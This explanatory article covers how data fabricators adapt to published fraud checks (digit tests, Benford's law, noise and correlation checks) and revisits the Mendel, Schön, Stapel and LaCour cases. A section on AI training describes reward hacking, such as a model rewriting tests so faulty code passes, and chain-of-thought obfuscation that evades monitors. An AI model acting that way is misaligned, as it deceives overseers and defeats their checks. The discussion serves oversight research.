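# How data fabricators adapt to known fraud checks, and what happens when AI models are trained against monitors

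## What a fraud check tests and why it matters that fabricators know it

Data fabrication is the invention of data that nobody collected, such as survey answers without an interview or blood pressures for patients whom no doctor examined. The official US definition, in the Office of Research Integrity's text on research conduct, *Introduction to RCR*, is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification is changing real measurements or leaving some out. Buyse, George and colleagues (1999), in *The role of biostatistics in the prevention, detection and treatment of fraud*, count both as fraud in clinical trials, but the two can leave different traces. A falsified data set usually keeps much of the noise and many of the relationships within the original measurements, while a fabricator has to invent these or take them from somebody else's data.

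Nobody knows how common fabrication is. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, cite a review of 21 anonymous surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to misconduct and about one in seven said they had seen it in a colleague. By April 2024, the public database of the blog Retraction Watch listed more than 47,000 retractions, including at least 1,630 for fabricated data, but these include only the fabrication that somebody caught.

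A fraud check is a test meant to separate fabricated data from genuine data. Statisticians publish their checks, so fabricators can read them.

### Consistency and plausibility

A consistency check tests whether reported numbers can all be true together. Crone and Green give the example of 25 people who rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a reported average of 6.98. Twenty-five whole numbers add up to a whole number, so the average could be 174/25 = 6.96 or 175/25 = 7.00, but not 6.98. The impossible figure could be a typing error or fraud, and the check does not show which. It also cannot detect a complete invented data set with correctly computed averages.

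A plausibility check tests whether numbers look like those from real measurements. The best-known one relies on Benford's law, which describes the leading digits of many natural data sets. The digit d comes first with probability log₁₀((d+1)/d), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. A long list of river lengths or town populations with as many leading 9s as leading 1s would look odd. That wouldn't prove the data were fabricated, because plenty of honest data break the law, such as adult heights in centimetres, which nearly all start with 1.

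A consistency check needs only arithmetic, but a plausibility check needs a standard of what is normal. That standard can be a general law or reference data, which is genuine data on the same question. Buyse and colleagues pointed out that a clinical trial with many hospitals provides its own reference data, because a statistician can compare each hospital with all the others.

### Single columns and the relations between them

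The marginal distribution of a variable is how its values are spread, ignoring every other variable. Joint structure is the set of relations between variables. Correlation, a common measure of these relations, runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two variables have no straight-line relation. The table below lists eight people's heights and three versions of their weights, all invented.

| Height (cm) | Weight as measured (kg) | Weight, fabrication A (kg) | Weight, fabrication B (kg) |
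|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 60 | 70 | 51 |
| 158 | 51 | 63 | 54 |
| 163 | 72 | 81 | 60 |
| 167 | 54 | 51 | 63 |
| 171 | 63 | 85 | 70 |
| 176 | 81 | 54 | 72 |
| 181 | 85 | 60 | 81 |
| 188 | 70 | 72 | 85 |
| **Correlation with height** | **0.64** | **−0.10** | **0.99** |

All three weight columns contain the same eight values in a different order, so they have the same average (67 kg) and the same spread, and no check on the weights alone could tell them apart. Comparing weight with height exposes both fabrications. The relation is too weak in fabrication A, where tall people are no heavier than short people, and too regular in fabrication B, where every taller person is also heavier. Eight people are too few to show that A is fabricated, since a small genuine sample can have a weak correlation by chance, but a few hundred would be enough.

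Relations are harder to invent than columns partly because there are so many of them. Ten variables have ten marginal distributions but 45 pairs, plus relations among three or more variables. Buyse and colleagues wrote that statistical methods for finding fraud all rest on the premise that plausible data are hard to invent, especially data with many variables. Software has since made inventing data easier, but the premise still holds to some extent. According to *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026), a consumer AI tool can produce convincing single data sets from physics experiments. A publication in that field typically shows five to ten data sets out of hundreds or thousands, and the tool could not yet produce the whole collection in a consistent way.

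### How often a check is wrong

A check's false-positive rate is the share of genuine data sets that it flags. Its power is the probability that it flags fabricated data. Anyone who runs a check chooses a threshold, and a stricter threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the power.

False positives are a serious problem because most data are genuine. Zimmer and Bousquet (2026) estimate in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* that roughly 2% of all published articles come from paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fraudulent research papers. If 20 of 1,000 papers are fake, a check with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 16 of the fakes and 49 of the 980 genuine papers. If every flag led to an accusation, about three in four accusations would be wrong. Crone and Green therefore treat a flag as grounds for a closer look, never as proof.

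Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare checks without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a check ranks a randomly chosen fake data set as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A check with a good AUROC can still catch few fakes at the very low false-positive rates that a fraud investigation needs.

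### Why a known check weakens

Most plausibility checks work the same way. The investigator computes a single number from the data, called a statistic, works out how it varies across genuine data sets, and flags values so extreme that genuine data produce them only, say, 5% of the time. This works as long as fabricated data tend to give extreme values. If the statistic has the same distribution in fabricated data as in genuine data, the check flags only 5% of the fakes too. Its power then equals its false-positive rate, its AUROC is 0.5, and it does no better than flagging 5% of data sets at random.

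The check's power can fall even lower. A fabricator who always puts the statistic in the middle of its normal range will never trigger the check. But genuine values scatter, so a long series of results that all sit in the middle is suspicious. To notice this, the investigator has to measure the scatter across data sets, which the original check doesn't do.

There is a general limit on what any check can do. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state it for detectors of machine-written text, though nothing in the derivation depends on text:

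power ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance

The total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here those of fake and genuine data. A yes-or-no property of a data set, such as "more than a quarter of the weights end in 0 or 5", has one probability among fakes and another among genuine data. The total variation distance is the largest gap between those two probabilities that any property can produce. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound follows because "the check flags this data set" is also a yes-or-no property. Its probability is the check's power among fakes and its false-positive rate among genuine data, so the gap between power and false-positive rate cannot exceed the total variation distance.

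Suppose the last digit of a recorded weight is 0 or 5 in 20% of genuine records, as chance would predict, and in 30% of fabricated ones, and that the fakes differ in no other way. The distance for a single record is then 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. A check that flags every 0 or 5 has a false-positive rate of 20% and a power of 30%. That gap of 10 percentage points is the largest the distance allows, yet the check is nearly useless.

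Among 100 independent records, genuine sets contain about 20 such endings, give or take 4, and the fabricator's sets contain about 30. The distance between the two distributions is about 0.75, up from 0.10 for one record. A check that flags any set with 28 or more such endings has a false-positive rate of about 3.4% and a power of about 70%. At that false-positive rate, the bound limits power to at most 79%.

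More records make detection easier because small differences add up. Chakraborty and colleagues used this point to answer an earlier argument that detection must become impossible as machine text approaches human text. If the distance between the two is 0.10 for a single sample, no detector can have an AUROC above about 0.6. But with more independent samples, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast. The researchers put the number of samples needed on the order of one over the square of the single-sample distance, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number needed.

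But if the fabricator hears about the last-digit check and drops the habit, the count of 0s and 5s will have the same distribution in fake and genuine data. The check then can't distinguish them, whether it has 100 records or 100,000.

A different statistic can help. The bound applies to each check separately, using the distance between the distributions of that check's statistic in real and fabricated data. This distance is never larger than the distance between the full data sets, because summarising data cannot create a difference, and it can be far smaller. In the table of heights and weights, it is zero for every statistic of weight alone, although the correlations between height and weight are far apart. A fabricator who knows the check has to match real data only on that statistic, while one who does not know which statistic the investigator will compute has to get everything right,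 including relations that nobody has yet thought of testing.

The exponential growth in the optimistic half of the theory assumes independent records from two fixed distributions. The best possible detector compares how probable the data are under each distribution, so it has to know both. Fraud investigators know the genuine distribution only through whatever reference data they can find, and they hardly know the fake one. The fake distribution also changes. In *Robust inference under Benford's law*, which studies traders aware of that law, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) note that machine-learning researchers call such change "concept drift". Technology changes the fake distribution too. According to *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), the established checks on arithmetic and digits are powerful when their assumptions hold, but they were not designed for papers that a language model writes from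 start to finish, including the tables.

### Three ways of adapting

Fabricated data can come to pass a check by deliberate design, by copying or by selection.

In deliberate design, the fabricator understands the check and builds data to satisfy it. This takes knowledge and effort, and it protects only against the checks the fabricator had in mind, so the natural response is to keep checks secret. Zimmer and Bousquet report that publishers do not disclose how their screening software works, because paper mills have become good at evading the best-known methods.

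A fabricator can reuse material that is genuine, or that got through before, and change parts of it without understanding it. Copied measurements keep the relationships among the original variables, including ones the copier has never heard of, so a plausibility check the copier didn't expect may find nothing. Copying is easier to detect when the same material appears more than once. Paper mills have probably relied on templates of ready-made sentences with exchangeable technical terms, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, and a reader can find the shared sentences only by comparing two such papers.

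Selection means that fakes vary, only those that pass the check survive, and later fakes are modeled on the survivors. This can be deliberate. Crone and Green warn that a fabricator could run the published tests in private and keep altering a data set until it passes. A check with 80% power misses one fake in five, so a fabricator who kept making new versions would need about five on average to get one that passes. The check would then have no power against the version that reaches the editor.

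Fabricated papers can also come to evade checks without anyone planning it. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) give three conditions for this kind of evolution: practices vary, the variation affects who succeeds, and newcomers copy the successful. Their subject is weak methods rather than fraud, and no researcher in their model cheats, but poor methods still spread because they yield more publications. The same logic applies to a paper mill that sends out many kinds of manuscript and makes more of whatever journals accept. Its manuscripts would drift towards what the checks miss even if no one there knew what the checks were.

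Keeping the method secret is a weak defence against selection, which depends only on the verdict. Every acceptance or rejection reveals a little about where the threshold lies. A check avoids this only if it is held-out, meaning that its results never feed back to the party being checked. Editors can hardly run a held-out check on submissions, because authors eventually learn whether the journal accepted their paper.

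It is often impossible to tell which route a given fake took. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* says that very little is known about how paper mills operate, and lists how they avoid detection among the open questions.

### The counterpart in AI training

A similar problem arises when training AI models. Developers train language models partly by reward. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as obtaining a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write code might rewrite the tests so that its faulty code passes.

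Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor is an automated system that reads this reasoning and flags misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how a monitor can catch reward hacking, since models often write openly what they are about to do. If the reward also depends on passing the monitor, training favours whatever passes, which can be honest work or obfuscation, where the misconduct continues but the signs the monitor looks for disappear.

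This adaptation happens by selection and requires no intention to deceive. Korbak and colleagues warn that even when the monitor plays no part in the reward, developers who use it to find and fix flaws in their training tasks might still put "evolutionary pressure" on the reasoning from one training run to the next. Better monitors would not necessarily help, because the reasoning may leave out the information they need to predict what the model will do. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) identifies such omissions as the most pressing way for this kind of oversight to fail.

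## Numbers invented by hand and the first digit tests

The first statistical fraud checks relied on the belief that people cannot imitate chance. Someone who invents data may know roughly what the results should be, but not how widely real results scatter. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher applied this idea to the famous pea counts that Gregor Mendel presented in 1865.

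### Mendel's peas

Mendel let hybrid peas fertilise themselves and counted how many offspring showed each form of a trait. His theory predicts a ratio of 3 to 1. One experiment gave 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, against a prediction of 5,493 and 1,831. Fisher measured such gaps with the chi-square statistic. It squares each difference between an observed and a predicted count, divides by the predicted count and adds up the results:

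χ² = 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831 ≈ 0.26

If the theory is right and only chance moves the counts, a comparison of this kind gives 1 on average. Scientists usually worry about large values, which mean that a theory fits badly, but Fisher worried that Mendel's were too small. He added up the equivalent of 84 such comparisons, so the total should have been about 84, but it was 41.6. He calculated that chance would produce a fit this close only 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and put the figure at about 2 in 100,000.

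Fisher also found counts that agreed with a wrong prediction. Mendel expected that among plants with the dominant form of a trait, hybrids would outnumber true-breeding plants 2 to 1. He grew ten offspring from each plant and classed the plant as true-breeding if all ten showed the dominant form. But each offspring of a hybrid has a 3/4 chance of showing it, so about (3/4)¹⁰ = 5.6% of hybrids would be misclassified as true-breeding. Among 600 plants, Mendel should have counted about 222 as true-breeding. He reported 201, almost exactly the 200 he expected. Fisher calculated that a count this low would occur by chance about once in 29 trials. A second experiment had a similar discrepancy, and he put the odds for the two combined at one in 444. He suspected an assistant "who knew too well what was expected", rather than Mendel himself.

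Franklin (2008) reports in *The Mendel-Fisher Controversy* that hardly anyone noticed the accusation until 1964, but that at least 50 publications have argued about it since. Franklin also notes that Mendel published awkward results, including a plant with 14 round seeds and 15 angular ones. Pires and Branco offer an explanation that doesn't involve invented numbers. If Mendel repeated an experiment whenever its fit was among the worst 20% that chance produces, and published the better of the two results, the overall fit of his data would be unremarkable. Mendel did repeat one experiment with a poor fit, but he published both results.

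Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, reject the accusation altogether. They argue that Fisher assumed too rigid a procedure, and that the results for two of the traits may come from the same plants and so not be independent. In their own analysis, the chi-square values add up to about what chance predicts. The review *Mendel: From genes to genome* (2022) reports that leading pea geneticists have taken opposite sides in the past decade. One of them suspects that whoever scored the peas put doubtful cases into the convenient category.

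The chi-square total cannot settle this, because invention, selective reporting and generous scoring all lower it. But nobody could have prepared for the chi-square test, which dates from 1900, sixteen years after Mendel's death.

### Last digits

Fisher's method needs a theory that predicts the counts, which most data don't have. A terminal-digit test needs only the last digit of each number. If a scale shows 71.3 kg, nothing about the person makes a final 3 more likely than a final 8, so in a long list of weights each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about 10% of the time. The investigator compares the ten counts with this prediction, again using chi-square. For genuine data, the statistic averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time.

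There is good evidence that people are bad at producing this kind of randomness. *Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) reports that people trying to produce random sequences usually switch between outcomes too often, and that they judge sequences with too many switches to be the most random. Twenty tosses of a fair coin contain a run of at least four heads or four tails about 77% of the time, but someone who switches too often will write down fewer such runs.

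In *Data fabrication*, Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995) told subjects to invent numbers for a "pick 3" lottery and to try to make the digits in all three places random. The subjects produced 2,760 lottery numbers, or 8,280 digits. Many failed to use the ten digits equally often. They did best in the leftmost place, but success in one place was not associated with success in another. The digits, from most to least popular, were 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8 and 5.

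The researchers argued that a real fabricator should do worse than the subjects, because fabricators concentrate on the leading digits, which give a number its size, and pay little attention to the last ones. They concluded that even a fabricator who expects a test of the last digits might fail it. The experiment gives this some support, since the subjects knew exactly what they had to achieve. But the result held for many subjects, not all, and it applies only to digits that people make up in their heads.

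Investigators who use the test often look for too many 0s and 5s. *Potential COVID-19 test fraud detection*, which applied the method to invoices from test centres, treats an excess of these digits as a sign of rounding and therefore of manipulation. But Mosimann and colleagues found that people who were trying to look random used 5 least and 0 third least. An investigator who looks only for an excess would miss this shortage, whereas the chi-square test detects both excesses and shortages.

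Honest numbers can fail digit tests too. The Embassy of Good Science's *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication*, a web page on research integrity, states that numbers are falsified if their digits are not uniformly distributed. That claim is much too strong, as an exchange about the journal *Nature* shows. Critics had claimed that the last digits of statistics published there were uneven, and blamed careless rounding. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* replied that the critics had used the wrong test and that the right one found nothing significant. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* then added more data, for a total of 371 p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect). Fifty-four of them ended in 1 and only 22 in 9, where an even spread would give about 37 each. The chi-square statistic for all ten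 digits is about 30, far above the threshold for significance.

Nobody in this exchange suspected mass fabrication. A likelier explanation is that p-values often have very few digits. In a p-value of 0.02, the last digit is also the first nonzero digit, and first digits follow a different rule from last digits.

### Benford's law

In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the first pages of books of logarithms wore out faster than the last ones, which suggested that people looked up numbers with low first digits more often. The physicist Frank Benford published the same pattern again in 1938, and it is now called Benford's law. It gives the share of values that begin with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The formula holds, for example, when data spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, with as many values between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. A quantity has to double to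 get from 100 to 200, the range where values begin with 1, and doubling covers log₁₀ 2, or 30.1%, of the distance from 100 to 1,000 on that scale. It has to grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, where values begin with 9, and that covers 4.6% of the distance.

The law extends to later digits. The probability that the second digit is d is the sum of log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)) over every possible first digit k from 1 to 9. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* (Eckhartt and Ruxton, 2023) lists the probabilities for the first four positions. Those for the first three positions are as follows.

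| Digit | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 30.1% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| 7 | 5.8% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 8.5% | 9.8% |

Under Benford's law, the digits are almost equally common from the third position on, so a terminal-digit test on long numbers is nearly the same as testing their last digit against Benford's law.

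Benford's law suits data that range over several powers of ten and have many small values and a few very large ones, such as river lengths or fishery catches. It also tends to hold for products, such as a price times a quantity. Eckhartt and Ruxton advise against using it for data with a bell-shaped or even spread, for numbers that people assign, such as identification numbers or drug doses, and for first digits when the study imposes a maximum or minimum. The first digits of a stock index that stays between 6,000 and 8,000 for years cannot follow the law, though its later digits may fit quite well.

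The tests work best with at least 200 numbers, but above roughly 3,000 they start to flag genuine data for tiny departures from Benford's law, which real data follow only approximately.

Auditors and tax inspectors adopted Benford's law as a fraud check because they assumed that fabricators spread first digits too evenly. The average first digit would be 5 if the digits 1 to 9 appeared equally often, but it is 3.44 under Benford's law.

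### Fabricators who satisfied the law by accident

In *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data* (2007), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann checked whether real scientific results follow Benford's law and fabricated ones don't. A Benford test can tell them apart only if both are true. He examined real and fabricated regression coefficients, which state how much one quantity changes with another, such as how much income rises with each extra year of schooling.

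Diekmann collected a large sample of real regression coefficients from published studies. Their first and second digits roughly followed Benford's law, or at least became steadily rarer from the lowest digit to the highest. He obtained fabricated coefficients from three experiments. According to his working paper, students in university statistics courses had to construct a table of regression coefficients that supported a given hypothesis. This task is closer to research fraud than inventing lottery numbers, because the students had a result to support and some idea of what such tables look like.

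Higher first digits were also steadily less common in the invented coefficients, which Diekmann called surprising. The second, third and fourth digits fitted Benford's law less well. He concluded that, at least for regression coefficients, investigators should pay less attention to the first digit and more to the later ones.

One possible reason is a habit of choosing small digits. Subjects in the lottery experiment chose 1, 2 and 3 most often even when they were trying to use all digits equally. A fabricator with the same habit would push the first digits of invented coefficients towards Benford's law without knowing about it. Fabricators also have to choose a first digit that makes each coefficient a believable size, and people who have seen many real tables may have picked up the pattern from them.

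Whatever the reason, the students came close to passing the first-digit test without trying to. A known check loses power when fabricators adapt to it, and some traders have since had reason to design their numbers around the law. But the first-digit test may have had little power over data like the students' even before anyone adapted to it. The most popular digit test could therefore be the weakest, since it examines the digit fabricators think about most.

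The evidence for this has limits. The subjects were students, the archived data list only 14 of them for the third experiment, and coefficients are just one kind of number. But the finding undermines the assumption behind the test. A valid test needs low rates of both false alarms and missed fakes, and in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, Diekmann and Jann (2010) thought it "very doubtful" that Benford's law could separate manipulated estimates from genuine ones.

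### The case for digit tests

Horton, Krishna Kumar and Wood (2020), in *Detecting Academic Fraud Using Benford Law*, tested the law on papers by James Hunton, an accounting professor. His co-authors and journals had retracted 37 of his papers over data that were probably false or invented. The researchers compared the first digits of all the numbers in the retracted papers with those in papers from the same journals and years that used similar methods. Hunton's papers departed significantly further from Benford's law. A statistical model of how closely each paper should follow the law flagged 24 of the retracted papers, or 70%.

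In a simulation, the researchers replaced first digits in the comparison papers at random. They had to change 47% of the digits to match the average departure in Hunton's papers, though changing 11% was enough to produce a significant difference. The test therefore has a fair chance of catching a paper in which most numbers are false, but a much smaller chance of catching one with a few altered results.

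Horton and colleagues then tested work by four other authors with retracted papers. These authors' numbers also departed from the law, except in their regression results. The exception fits Diekmann's finding that when his students invented regression results, higher first digits were less common. Hunton's regression results, however, did depart from the law.

Eckhartt and Ruxton make a broader case. They accept Diekmann's point about later digits and blame part of the method's poor record on the choice of statistic. The usual chi-square test compares the frequency of every digit with the law. They recommend starting with a simpler version that compares only the average digit:

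χ² = N × (observed average − Benford average)² / Benford variance

Here N is the number of values, and results above 3.84 occur 5% of the time if the data follow the law. They applied it to five sets of timings from studies of animal behaviour, such as how long a fish takes to leave a shelter. Journals had retracted two of the studies over irregular data, and nobody had questioned the other three. The retracted sets scored 12.5 and 27.5 on the first digit and 9.6 and 25.2 on the second. None of the other sets scored above 2.9. The usual chi-square test also flagged both retracted sets, but it flagged the first digits of one of the other sets too, probably wrongly.

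The clear separation between the retracted sets and the others may partly reflect their sizes. The retracted sets have 1,063 and 1,436 values, while the others have between 106 and 316, and for a given departure from Benford's law the test statistic grows in proportion to the number of values. If the smaller retracted set had contained only 316 values and its first digits had departed from the law by the same amount, it would have scored about 3.7, too low to flag. In the smallest comparison set, the average second digit was further from Benford's value than in either retracted set, but 106 values are too few to make that difference significant. The result shows that the test can find a real problem in a large data set, but it gives little evidence of how often the test would flag genuine sets of the same size.

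The problem it found was also unusual for a digit test. Both retracted sets contained unexplained duplicates, and the repeated values skewed the digits, which can happen even if no one was bad at imitating chance. Eckhartt and Ruxton also tried a one-sided test designed to catch naive fabricators who use too many high first digits. It flagged neither set because their average first digits were too low.

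Eckhartt and Ruxton present digit tests as a screen and advise investigators to run the same test on comparable data that nobody suspects, ideally without knowing which set is which. Horton and colleagues consider it much more difficult for a fabricator to beat the test, because the fake data would have to give the desired results and also follow Benford's law. However, the first digits of the numbers Diekmann's students invented already roughly followed the law, though the students weren't trying to match it. In later experiments that paid researchers to fake data, digit tests did no better than guessing.

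## Fabricators who prepared for some checks and were caught by others

Co-authors, referees and rival laboratories mostly ask whether a paper's results make sense, so a fabricator has to satisfy them first. Few readers count how often each digit appears in the data. Investigators have reconstructed four prominent cases in enough detail to compare the checks the data passed with the evidence that exposed the fraud. Two of the fabricators admitted shaping data to convince readers; that the other two did so is an inference from the numbers.

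### Jan Hendrik Schön

The German physicist Jan Hendrik Schön worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American company Lucent. Around 2000 he began to report sensational results with organic materials, including plastics that conducted electricity without resistance, lasers made from organic crystals and transistors made of single molecules. By 2001 he was publishing a paper every eight days, according to *September 2002* (Garisto, 2022). Other laboratories tried and failed to repeat the results, but the technique might simply have been hard to master.

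The science journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich interviewed 125 scientists and editors for *Plastic Fantastic*, her book on the affair. In a review for American Scientist (2009), the historian David Kaiser recounts that Schön adjusted his data to match established predictions, and that referees unintentionally helped him. A referee might ask whether he had checked for a particular effect or measured a particular quantity. Schön then knew which result was missing and could supply it, in line with expectations. Garisto, who also draws on Reich, traces Schön's habit of adjusting data to his student years at the University of Konstanz, where he began to smooth his measurements to bring them closer to accepted values.

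Schön was exposed through the noise in his data, which no referee had asked about. Noise is the small random errors in real measurements, and it differs every time. In 2002 researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that two of Schön's papers on different materials contained strikingly similar curves. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes how, when one curve was laid over the other, the noise at both ends matched down to each wiggle. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same noise at one end of a curve in a third paper, on another material.

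This is strong evidence because two independent curves are very unlikely to have matching noise. Suppose each curve has 20 points, and noise is equally likely to push each point above or below the smooth trend. The probability that the two curves agree on the direction at all 20 points is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Schön said he had mixed up two figures, and he published a correction. That could explain one pair of curves, but Sohn and McEuen found two more sets and eventually had suspicions about six papers.

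Bell Labs appointed a committee under the Stanford physicist Malcolm Beasley. The committee could not check the claims against original records, because Schön had deleted nearly all his raw data files and no working devices remained. But electronic drafts of his papers still contained the numbers behind the plots. One paper plotted the resistance of a plastic called polythiophene against temperature at several densities of electric charge. Multiplying or dividing a curve by a constant changes its size but not the pattern of its noise, and dividing one of these curves by 3.96 reproduced another exactly, except at a single point, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002).

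Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, sorted the allegations against Schön into three groups: substituted data, results with unrealistic precision, and results that contradicted known physics. One manuscript in the second group reported the voltages that his insulating films could withstand. The values followed a bell curve so closely that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get such a close fit.

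This is because random scatter shrinks relative to the total as measurements accumulate. Suppose one range of voltages should contain 10% of the values. With 50 measurements, 5 should fall in that range, give or take 2, so a chart of the counts looks ragged. With 5,000 measurements, 500 should fall there, give or take 21, and the chart looks smooth. Fisher had raised the same objection to Mendel's peas, whose counts were too close to the theory. Schön had also matched his films' voltages to a familiar curve that was wrong for this experiment, where physicists expected a different one.

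The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. Six others were troubling, but the evidence was not compelling, and two had no clear connection to a publication. Bell Labs fired Schön.

Schön admitted to part of the tailoring. He had replaced some measurements with curves calculated from equations, and Physics Today quotes him telling the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better." He maintained that he had really observed the effects and was only presenting them more convincingly. Reich concluded, based partly on the correspondence about 17 of his submissions, that he used referee reports as a guide. There is no sign that he prepared for a comparison of noise across papers. His calculated curves had too little noise, while his copied curves had realistic noise that a second experiment could not have reproduced exactly.

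He also misjudged some of the physics. Sarachik (2009), in a review of *Plastic Fantastic*, credits him with knowing which claims would cause the most excitement, but notes that some of his devices needed voltages that would have destroyed them. Physicists could have objected to this without seeing any data, but the fraud was exposed only when they noticed the repeated noise.

### Diederik Stapel

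Schön did at least some real experiments, but the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel invented entire studies, including the participants. Three young researchers at Tilburg University reported him in August 2011, and the three universities where he had worked set up committees to examine everything he had published. Levelt (2013), who chaired the Tilburg committee, reports that 55 of the 137 publications were fraudulent. The committees also found serious evidence of fraud in another 10 papers and at least some fraudulent data in 10 dissertations.

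In his memoir *Ontsporing* ("Derailment"), Stapel wrote, "I faked research data and invented studies that had never happened" (quoted in Science Integrity Digest, 2019). Neuroskeptic's *How Diederik Stapel Became A Science Fraud* discusses Nick Brown's English translation. In a passage that appears in *Derailed*, the Association for Psychological Science's review of the book, Stapel recalls listing the effects he needed and typing in the participants' answers row by row. He then ran the statistical analysis and, if it did not give the planned result, changed the answers until it did.

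This procedure satisfied the check that mattered most to Stapel, since the published analysis always supported the hypothesis. A digit test would have done little to detect it. Participants in such experiments often answer on a scale from 1 to 7, so each answer is a single digit, and genuine answers need not use all seven digits equally often.

Stapel also took care to make his hypotheses believable. In a magazine profile reproduced in Art of the Prank's *Sociopathic Social Research*, he told the writer that he always made sure an experiment was reasonable and followed from earlier research, so that it looked like the next step everyone was waiting for. A reviewer checking whether the finding was plausible would have had good reason to think it was.

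The committees' account makes him look less skilled. In their interim report, which Scientific American covered in 2011, they noted that Stapel's effects were large, that outliers and missing answers were rare, and that the data seldom refuted a hypothesis. Real participants skip questions, misunderstand instructions and give odd answers. The committees also found implausibly high factor loadings, which measure how closely the answers to a question follow the trait it is supposed to capture. Stapel had produced the relations his hypotheses required but had made some of them too regular, as in a table where every taller person is also heavier.

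According to *Falende wetenschap* (2012), the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees' final report on the case, three other young researchers in Tilburg had earlier told faculty managers about irregularities in data sets that Stapel had supplied, and two professors had thought his data were too good to be true. None of these warnings led to an investigation. The three researchers who finally prompted one spent months collecting details before they went to the head of their department.

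*The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, a reply published in Univers, argues that the flaws look obvious only in hindsight. The committees could read all of the work and already knew that most of it was fraudulent. Reviewers saw one paper at a time, by a respected scientist, and each paper made a plausible prediction. This is a fair defence of the reviewers of any single paper, because a large effect or a complete set of answers can occur in honest research and becomes suspicious when it recurs in study after study. It does not cover the managers who received warnings about the data sets themselves.

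Stapel was unprepared when people began to ask where his studies had taken place. He had described an experiment at Utrecht's railway station, and as suspicion grew he went there to look for a spot that matched the description, but he could not find one. A believable setting had been enough for the paper, but an investigator could go to the station and check.

Stapel himself described deliberately tailoring his fabrications, though he is a poor witness. The article on Error Statistics (2015) calls his memoir "seemingly honest" but points out that he had deceived people for years. The committees independently established that he fabricated data, but his own account is the only evidence of what he thought would look convincing.

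### Michael LaCour

A fabricator can avoid overly neat answers like Stapel's by starting from real people's answers. Michael LaCour, a graduate student in political science at UCLA, appears to have done this. In 2014 he and Donald Green, a senior political scientist, published a paper in *Science* about short doorstep conversations on same-sex marriage. The paper reported that when the canvasser was gay and said so, voters' attitudes improved and stayed improved for months. Earlier research had found that canvassing rarely has lasting effects. Green has said the first results surprised him so much that he wanted a replication, and LaCour supplied a second study with the same result.

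David Broockman, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to run a similar experiment, but he and Joshua Kalla could not get nearly as many people to take part as LaCour had reported. The firm that had supposedly conducted LaCour's surveys told them it had not. Broockman, Kalla and the political scientist Peter Aronow then examined the data LaCour had posted and published their findings as *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* in May 2015.

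The survey's main question was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their feelings towards a group from 0 to 100. Genuine answers pile up at round numbers such as 50 and 100, and LaCour's first wave of data had these piles. But the data was statistically indistinguishable from the answers in a national survey, the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project. LaCour's respondents were supposed to be voters from particular neighbourhoods around Los Angeles, so their answers should have differed from those of the country as a whole.

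The later waves had the opposite fault. In LaCour's data, the changes from one wave to the next looked like small random errors drawn from a bell curve. When researchers ask real people the same question again, many repeat their earlier round number and a few move a long way. A person who first answers 50 is more likely to answer 50 or 70 the next time than 53. Broockman and colleagues concluded that a simple procedure would produce nearly all the irregularities. It would take a random sample of the national survey as the first wave and add random noise to create the later ones.

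The first wave could have passed any plausibility check on its marginal distribution, because real people had probably given those answers. But no existing survey contained the later answers of people whom LaCour's canvassers had supposedly visited, so somebody had to invent them. The investigators needed both the posted file and the survey it resembled to expose the data.

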